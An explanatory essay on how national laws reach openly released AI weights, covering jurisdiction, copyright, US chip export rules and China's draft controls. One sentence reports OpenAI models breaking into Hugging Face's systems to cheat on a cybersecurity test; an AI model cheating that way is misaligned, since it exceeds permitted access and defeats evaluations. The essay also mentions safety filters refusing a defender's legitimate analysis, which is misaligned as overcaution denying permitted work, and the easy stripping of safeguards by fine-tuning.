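# Which Country's Law Can Reach Openly Released AI Model Weights

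## Open weights and the kinds of jurisdiction

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer, the organisation that trained it, has put its weights online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine how it responds to a user's input. Anyone who has the weights can change the model and run it on their own machines in any country.

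Published model weights are awkward for a government to regulate because law mostly works through places and people, such as a factory, a shop or a company with a registered office. The government has to pick a fact that brings the model, or somebody dealing with it, under its authority. This fact, called a jurisdictional hook, could be the place where the developer trained the model, the country where the developer is incorporated, the place where people download the weights, or the place where people use the outputs. The four hooks differ a good deal in whom they cover and how easily that party can avoid them.

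### What a developer gives up on release

Model weights are stored as large files. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The developer uploads the files to a host, a service that stores models and lets people download them, usually along with a licence and some code for running the model. The best-known host is Hugging Face, an American company. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that it held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. The paper treats "open-weight" as a narrower term than "open source" because many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or the training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

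Once a model's weights are on one host, other hosts mirror the files and people share them over peer-to-peer networks, where every downloader also supplies pieces of the file to others and there is no central server to shut down. People also modify the models, most often by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. Others round off the weights to make the files smaller, or blend two models together, and then upload the result under a new name. A host can spot an exact copy by computing its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check misses modified versions. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a person can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it. The original developer may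 also never learn that anyone has copied or changed the model, or why.

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access runs the model on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse, close a fraudster's account and quickly replace the model with a corrected version. A developer that publishes its weights loses these powers over the copies.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model on their own hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face wanted AI help analyzing a log of more than 17,000 attack events, but the leading labs' safety filters could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai,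 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company. This use was legitimate, but Z.ai would have been equally unable to see a criminal's use.

Revocation is no more effective. The developer can delete its own page on the host, but copies that others have downloaded remain, and enforcing a licence depends on the developer's ability to find and sue whoever breaks it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms forbade.

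The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one keeps working. The old version's safeguards may not last. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip safeguards from open-weight models, and users sometimes weaken them by accident when they fine-tune for an unrelated purpose.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer still controls its own hosted service, its staff and money, and, most importantly, whether to publish its next model. Moonshot AI faced that decision in July 2026 with Kimi K3. A regulator can usefully give orders about the things the developer still controls, but the developer cannot comply with an order to recall a model that has been out for a month.

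### A test case

Suppose a company incorporated in country A rents chips in a data centre in country B and trains a model there. It posts the weights on a host in country C. A user in country D downloads them, removes the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and uses the modified model to write fraudulent messages to people in country E, who lose their savings.

Some of these countries are often the same. If an American company trains a model in Texas and posts the weights on Hugging Face, A, B and C are all the United States. This removes most of the difficulty for the US government, but not for D or E. The case with five separate countries is useful because it shows how strong a basis for jurisdiction each connection provides on its own.

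### Making law, hearing cases, compelling obedience

When people ask whether a country "has jurisdiction" over the company in A, they may mean any of three things. The standard definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published in 2018. It does not bind anyone, but courts and academics lean on it heavily. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets the definitions out:

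- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority "to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". E's parliament uses it when it passes a statute on AI fraud.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. E's judges use it when they hear a victim's claim.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use the state's power "to compel compliance with law". E's officials use it when they freeze a bank account or arrest someone.

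A court in one country can decide a case under another country's law. Dutch courts, for example, heard a case against Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills in Nigeria, and they decided liability under Nigerian law. Similarly, the victims in E might sue the company in A, and A's judges might well apply the law of E.

Lawyers disagree about how far international law limits the courts. The *Restatement* holds that, immunities aside, customary international law generally sets no limit on jurisdiction to adjudicate, but Ryngaert argues that there must be some real connection between the case and the state. The dispute matters less for model developers because domestic law often requires a connection anyway. American courts, for instance, look for sufficient contacts between the defendant and the United States.

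### The accepted grounds for making law

Under the *Restatement*, jurisdiction to prescribe requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. TLBlog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional connections, four of which bear on model weights. The other two, universal jurisdiction and jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, have little bearing. Universal jurisdiction covers crimes such as piracy and genocide. States widely accept jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality for terrorism, but less clearly for other conduct.

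The simplest basis for jurisdiction is territory, which lets a state make law for people, property and conduct inside its borders. Effects jurisdiction lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory" (*Restatement*, quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*). The usual example is a price-fixing cartel formed abroad that raises prices at home. Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, as the United States does when it forbids American businesses to bribe foreign officials. The protective principle covers foreign acts against the security of the state or a few other basic interests. The classic examples are espionage and counterfeiting.

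| Country | What happens there | Most natural ground | Who is physically there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company is incorporated | Nationality | The company's legal seat, probably its managers and money |
| B | Training on rented chips | Territory | The data centre's owner |
| C | The host stores and serves the weights | Territory | The host |
| D | The user downloads and fine-tunes | Territory | The user |
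| E | People receive the messages and lose money | Effects | The victims |

Any of the five states could also invoke the protective principle if it regarded the model as a threat to its security. International law gives states a good deal of room to decide what threatens them.

So five governments may all have a valid claim at once, and customary international law does not rank their claims. The previous *Restatement*, from 1987, said that states must weigh their own interests against those of others before regulating. The *Restatement (Fourth)* dropped this as an international duty because it found too little state practice to support it.

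It is less certain how weak a connection can be and still support jurisdiction. Ryngaert's handbook chapter *International jurisdiction law* gives the example of American courts that accepted jurisdiction in a foreign bribery case because emails had passed through a server in the United States. He objects that people lack fair notice, since they cannot foresee every law that the routing of their traffic might trigger. The same objection applies to a developer whose files pass through, or could reach, a hundred countries. In website cases, courts have often asked whether the person behind the site targeted the country or merely failed to block access from it.

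### The Lotus rule, and laws that nobody can enforce

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and people aboard the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France objected, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court ruled for Turkey in 1927.

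The Court gave states more freedom to make law than to use force. It found no general ban on applying a state's rules to acts abroad, and it left states "a wide measure of discretion". But without a permissive rule, which in practice generally means a treaty or the other state's consent, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey complied with this limit because Demons was in a Turkish port. The article of the Turkish penal code that France believed the prosecutors had used applied only if the foreigner was arrested in Turkey.

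The judgment's permissive rule no longer describes practice very well, since states now tend to base jurisdiction on one of the recognised grounds rather than on a general freedom. Its strict rule against enforcement abroad has held up. Ryngaert calls extraterritorial enforcement "outright prohibited" in principle and notes that states have occasionally broken the rule. Israel did so in 1960, when its agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, and the Security Council responded with a resolution.

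Open weights can leave a country able to prescribe law for a developer but unable to enforce it. Suppose E passes a law that fines any developer whose model someone uses to defraud E's residents. The harm in E is substantial, so E has a reasonable claim to prescribe. E's regulator fines the company in A, which has no office, staff or bank account in E and does not pay. E cannot send officers to A. It can ask A for help, but states may refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that rests on too weak a connection, and they may refuse to extradite someone for conduct that their own law permits. If A refuses, E's law is still valid but the fine goes unpaid. Ryngaert writes that a claim to prescribe can remain "dead-letter" without international cooperation.

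The UK's data protection regulator is in a similar position. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures it collected online, more than £7.5 million. Clearview argued that UK law did not cover it. A tribunal agreed with the company in 2023, a higher tribunal allowed the Commissioner's appeal in part in October 2025, and the case reached the Court of Appeal on October 19, 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). After four years, the parties are still arguing about whether the law applies. If the Commissioner wins, the fine will still have to be collected from a company based in the United States.

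Collection can be slow even when the defendant is close by. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The delay there arises because an Irish court must confirm each fine before it falls due, and unlike E's problem, it will be resolved with time.

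States can get around the *Lotus* rule without breaking it. They can wait for a manager to enter the country, seize property located there, or make compliance a condition of selling in their market. They can also give orders to a local third party, such as a host or an internet provider. Whether they may order a local provider to hand over data it stores abroad remains unsettled, though the United States now does so by statute. All of these methods depend on someone or something being inside the country, and E in the test case starts with only the victims there.

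### Four questions for every hook

Four practical questions therefore distinguish the jurisdictional hooks better than their standing in international law does.

1. Who must obey? It could be the developer, the owner of the chips, the host, the user who fine-tunes, or a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that runs the model in its own work or product. With so many hands on the model, it is often hard to say whose act caused the harm, and a rule addressed to the developer may miss the user in D altogether.
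2. Does that party have people or assets within the state's reach? The company's home country can nearly always answer yes. E can answer yes only if the company happens to do business there.
3. How cheaply can the party avoid the rule by moving? Renting chips in a different country probably costs a developer much less than giving up a large market. A victim's location is harder still to rearrange, at least for a fraudster who wants that victim's money.
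4. What can the rule still do after release? Before publication, an order to the developer can stop the weights from getting out. Afterwards the same order can punish the developer and perhaps make the next one more careful, but the copy on the machine in D stays where it is, and only a rule that binds the user there, or whoever that user passes it to, has any effect on it.

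## Where the model was trained

In the test case, the training run takes place in Country B, which could require a licence for large runs, restrict the data developers may use, or require safety tests before the weights leave the training site. But it is often hard to say where a model was trained.

### The data centre, the engineers and the chips

Training a model takes thousands of chips, which process batches of text or images while software adjusts the weights after each batch. The engineers who start the run and fix it when it fails can work remotely from another country. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best chips, which are made in Taiwan. The "place of training" could therefore mean where the data centre is, where the engineers are, or where the chips come from.

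For an American company that trains in Texas with its own staff, all of these point to the United States except the Taiwanese factory. But if a team in Beijing rents a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, then Malaysia can base a claim on the building, China on the people and the United States on the chips.

A developer can also split one training run across several countries. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites exchange and average their changes. This takes much less network traffic than exchanging changes after every batch. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, an open-weight model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The model is small, but no single country could plausibly claim to be the place where it was trained.

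Copyright law and US export control use different tests for where a model was trained. Copyright depends on where someone makes a copy, usually the data centre, while US export control depends mainly on the chips and on who gets to use them.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright is the clearest example of a law that depends on where training happens, because each country's copyright law generally covers only copying within that country. The UK statute gives the owner of a photograph the exclusive right to copy it "in the United Kingdom". A developer that trains on photographs copies them when it downloads them, stores them and loads them into the chips' memory. English law can treat those copies as infringements if the developer makes them in England, but not if it makes them on a server in Virginia.

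Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the English company had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available weights. Stability answered that the training had taken place abroad. In December 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused to dismiss the training claim before trial. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty later accepted there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. Getty abandoned the training claim, along with a claim about the model's outputs, and its database right claim fell away too.

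Stability was easy to sue in England because it was incorporated there, but that did not bring copying in other countries under English copyright law. The High Court did not decide whether the training would have been lawful if done in London. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge required her order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn this part of the case and that she had not ruled on it.

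Getty also sued Stability in the United States. It filed first in Delaware, where Stability, an English company, disputed the court's authority over it, and again in California in August 2025. The court where a claimant can most easily sue may therefore be unable to apply the law that would help the claimant most.

Getty's other copyright claim in London concerned the finished weights. It alleged secondary infringement under UK law, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at downstream dealings with infringing goods. A person who imports an "infringing copy" for business purposes is liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops a publisher from printing pirated books in a country where that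 is legal and then shipping them to London.

Getty applied this to the model in four steps:

1. Weights are an "article", even though they are a file and not a physical object.
2. Stability imported that article by making it available in the UK.
3. Training the model in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright, because training involves copying the photographs.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, whether or not any photograph is stored in them.

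*Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) identifies the third step as the basis of Getty's claim. In her ruling of November 4, 2025, the judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The weights did not qualify because they had never stored the photographs, although the photographs had influenced them during training. Getty therefore lost its claims over importing, possessing or dealing with the model (HSF Kramer, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). It won only a very limited trade mark point.

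In December 2025 the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She reasoned that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the question for an AI model before. She called it a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

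If Getty wins, training abroad will no longer be a complete defence in the UK. Courts would ask whether the training would have been illegal had it taken place there. World IP Review noted during the trial that a ruling for Getty could restrict the supply of foreign-trained models to UK users. The import rule exempts private and domestic use, however, and the possession rule covers only people acting in the course of a business. The ruling could therefore expose a British company that builds a product on an open-weight model to liability, but not a hobbyist who keeps the same file at home.

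The judge's reading also depends on the weights containing no copies. A week after her ruling, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the lyrics were therefore reproduced in the parameters. If the weights do contain a copy, anyone who downloads them makes another copy in their own country, and it no longer matters where the developer trained the model. Models differ in how much they memorise, so a court may have to decide separately for each one whether its weights contain copies.

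### Should copyright cover training abroad?

Copyright rules on training vary by country. Japan's copyright statute allows copying for information analysis, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The UK's exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A developer can therefore train in Japan and offer the model to British customers. *Location Is All You Need*, an article from a Columbia law journal, discusses this choice of where to train.

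The main argument for extending copyright to models trained abroad is that strict countries' rules otherwise achieve little. Their authors and photographers still face competition from the model, while the data centre and its jobs go elsewhere. Supporters can point to US patent law, under which importing a product made abroad by a process patented in the United States counts as infringement. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a US appeals court held that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. Model weights are much more like information, so Congress would probably have to change the statute before it could serve as a template for AI.

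Opponents rely on the territorial principle. They argue that if the UK may penalise training that Japan allows, other countries may penalise training that the UK allows, and a developer that distributes its model everywhere would have to follow the strictest rule. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has criticised the EU on these grounds for a recital in its AI Act stating that developers should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train.

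It can also be hard to prove where a model was trained and on what data. Getty could not show where the training had happened even after a full trial against a company in the same city. If a country's rule depends on whether foreign training would have been illegal under its own law, its courts need to know which works the developer used, and developers often keep their training data secret. A duty to disclose training data would help, but the country would need a way to enforce it against foreign developers.

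The practical case for extension looks weakest for open weights, because an importer may have had no part in the training and no records of it.

### How US law follows the chips

The United States reaches training abroad through hardware. Its main tool is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. The EAR cover goods in the United States and American goods anywhere. They also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad, under what is known as the foreign direct product rule. For an AI chip, it works like this:

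1. Nvidia designs the chip in California, and a factory in Taiwan makes it with American software and machinery.
2. Because of that software and machinery, and because the chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list, the chip is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States.
3. The EAR then apply to later movements of the chip: exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Taiwanese server maker may need an American licence to sell to a Thai data centre.
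4. Whether it does need one depends on the destination, the customer and the use.

The origin of goods is not a traditional ground for making law. The United States can appeal to the protective principle, since it says Chinese access to these chips threatens its security. In practice, the rule works largely because chipmakers and server companies want to keep buying American technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same idea to weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, and a matching foreign direct product rule covered such weights produced abroad with controlled chips. A company with no American staff or offices could thus have needed US permission to send the weights of a model it trained in its own country to another country. The control did not cover openly published weights. BIS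 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control list entry for weights.

The older rules on chips remained, and one of them depends on the customer's nationality. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. The January 2025 framework had moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the framework. BIS confirmed that it still applied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. The guidance did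 not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could often avoid these rules by renting computing power over a network. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing this service was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chips stayed in Malaysia, for example, and only the customer's data and results crossed the border.

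BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to later serve a Chinese developer above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export.

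"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a few hundred of the newer Blackwell chips. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

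The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Customers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the transaction. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat because they need new chips every year or two.

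### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

The most prominent dispute over these rules concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that released the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese firms without a licence. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules.

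Kratsios made two allegations about chips, which raise different legal questions. If Moonshot bought the servers, someone probably needed a licence to supply them, wherever they were located. If a Thai company owned the servers and Moonshot only rented time on them, the rental itself was not an export under BIS's position at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

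Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, meaning that it trained its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Most of the public replies addressed that charge. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had come out only two weeks before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Chinese spokesperson in Washington called the American claims unsubstantiated. As of July 24, Moonshot itself had made no statement (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

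In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a different deal. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the documents describe an August agreement to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Even if the documents are accurate, the agreement cannot explain how Moonshot trained K3, because it came after the model's release.

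### What the chip rules can stop

Training a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware from a small number of suppliers, most of which could lose business by defying US rules, so the United States has real influence before a model exists. In the week BIS announced the November rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule could affect Moonshot without binding it directly, because it put the data centre's supply of chips at risk.

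Smuggling weakens the rule. Stan cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China. The controls still seem to raise prices, since Bloomberg put the Qingyang price at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. But a drone distributor with one bank loan is a much harder target for American officials than Nvidia is.

Before the November rule, developers could also move their training runs to another country. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes Moonshot's reported search for Nvidia chips in Europe earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that the company mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training clusters. Moving helps less now because the new rule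 applies worldwide. Splitting a run across data centres might still help, because it isn't obvious that two unrelated data centres become "linked" when a customer connects them for a single training run, as Prime Intellect did with its volunteers' and partners' machines.

More efficient training makes any fixed threshold less effective. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A cluster of 760 such chips, at the new threshold, could do the same work in about five months. V3 is an old model now, and the figure leaves out earlier experiments. Still, a developer could train a useful open-weight model without renting a "significant" amount of computing power.

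Chinese chips are another way around the American rules. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. The same year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Domestic chips were therefore a possible substitute, but a difficult one. BIS has tried to extend its reach to them too, warning in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology in breach of the EAR, so anyone using them risked breaking US law. A Chinese developer using Chinese chips in China has little reason to fear that warning, though a company with business in the United States might.

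None of these rules affects weights that are already public, because the EAR do not treat weights as contraband based on the chips used to train them. If American officials proved that Moonshot had trained K3 on illegally supplied servers, they could punish the suppliers, but not the people who have downloaded K3. If Getty wins its appeal, an English court could come closer to treating weights as contraband on copyright grounds, but it could hold liable only those who import or deal in the weights in the UK.

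## Where the developer is incorporated or headquartered

A developer can rent chips in a new country within weeks, but moving the company takes longer because staff, bank accounts and investors may have to move too. The developer's home country therefore has a firmer hold on it than the country where it trained the model. A company can have more than one home country, for example if it is incorporated in one and headquartered in another.

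### Four ways to place a company

Alibaba, which makes the open-weight Qwen models, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, runs its business from Hangzhou and lists its shares in New York and Hong Kong. Whether a law aimed at "Chinese companies" covers it depends on which of these facts the law uses to define the term.

The company in the test case is incorporated in A. Suppose also that its managers and engineers work in F, that its parent company is headquartered in G, and that it sells customers in E subscriptions to a hosted version of its model.

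| Test | Country | What that country can act on | How hard it is to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | The company's registration and any assets there | Fairly easy, though taxes and investors' contracts can get in the way |
| Headquarters | F | Managers, engineers, computers, bank accounts | Hard, because people have to move |
| Ultimate parent | G | The parent, which controls the subsidiary's board and money | Takes a sale or a restructuring |
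| Doing business | E | Sales revenue and access to customers | The company has to give up the market |

In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. Regulators who worry about shell companies often don't rely on that test alone. The US chip rules, for example, depend partly on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

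E can enforce its law more easily here than in the original test case, where its only link was the victims. It can collect a fine from the developer's subscription revenue or ban further sales. But a developer that posts its weights for free and sells nothing may do no business in E.

The developer's home country has the best chance of stopping a release. Until the upload, the weights sit on machines that the company controls, and a few people decide whether to publish them. The country can require a licence, threaten those people with fines or prison, or stop them from leaving. China uses several of these methods. It has required generative AI services to register since 2023, and an article on Lawfare describes registration as a condition of survival for developers there. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) links to the newspaper's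 report of travel curbs on top AI staff at private firms.

In June 2026, the United States used its power as Anthropic's home state to order the company to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide. Anthropic could comply because it had never published the weights. The government lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place.

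### China's talks with its own developers

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, officials discussed both closed and open models, as well as prosecuting leaks and theft of AI technology under the national security law. Two of Reuters' sources said that any limits might apply only to future models.

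The Financial Times reported further details later in July, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Foreigners would no longer have been able to download the weights of China's most advanced models but could still have used the models online. The ministry was considering its catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Companies warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and lose them users abroad.

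Reuters could not find out how the limits would work, but it pointed to a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court had convened in May. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed there:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to make a filing with the regulator.
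2. Strategic and frontier technology would go through a security assessment and face real export controls.
3. Developers would generally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a tightly controlled group.

One scholar made this proposal before the reported meetings. Others have gone further. Huang Li, another Chinese researcher, wants the government to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons.

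### Why Beijing might prefer openness

Cheung and Wang give several reasons why publishing weights suits the Chinese government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five percent of America's computing power. If Chinese companies publish their models, developers elsewhere can improve them on their own hardware. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the published models. And Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access.

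Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, makes a diplomatic case for open releases, arguing that countries that adopt Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards that go with them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that releases have won Chinese startups attention, investors and staff while they lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

A senior engineer at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, also has better models. This is only partly convincing. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of roughly twenty H100 chips that a criminal group can rent by the hour.

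Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might eventually decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could prompt that decision, but he does not expect fear of dissidents to do so, because China already monitors its own internet closely. He writes that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

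### The October draft

On October 16 the Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. A post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, set out the main limits, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The draft would:

- ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of models trained on "important data", whatever their size;
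- restrict AI agents above a certain performance level, and ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work;
- set thresholds for large models at 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten.

Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold, but a developer above a threshold could still publish its weights. The ministry said in Xinhua's *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) that open-source releases of AI technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as the company files. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access through apps or a programming interface. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though licensing would be easier where the risk is fairly low, such as on a company's own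 cloud.

The draft is much looser than the July proposal reported in the Financial Times, which would have ended foreigners' access to the downloads. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) cites two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft and say it reflects many of the companies' concerns.

In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (2026) requires registration for selling ownership to someone abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, letting a foreign party take control of the technology's owner, and any other case the ministry expressly names. Yuyuan Tantian says DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and may now release models openly and license them overseas. According to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas*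 (2026), MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some not yet released. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also became public in October (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)).

Registration gives the ministry advance notice of a release and a chance to intervene. The draft's bans could matter more, since it prohibits exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restricts technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can do both, so an official who read these entries broadly could stop its release. The public comment period ended on November 15.

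### What the Entity List does to a foreign developer

A foreign government cannot expect a Chinese company to obey an order to keep its weights private, but it can make it harder for the company to do business. The main American tool is the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. After the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, in November 2026, no American company could sell it technology without a licence, as Bonifacic (2026) explains in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

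These restrictions cover what goes to the company, so an American who downloads a listed developer's weights exports nothing and needs no licence. The listed developer can also download American open-weight models, because published software generally falls outside the export rules. An American company could face legal problems if it gave the developer unpublished technical help, such as private advice on fixing the model.

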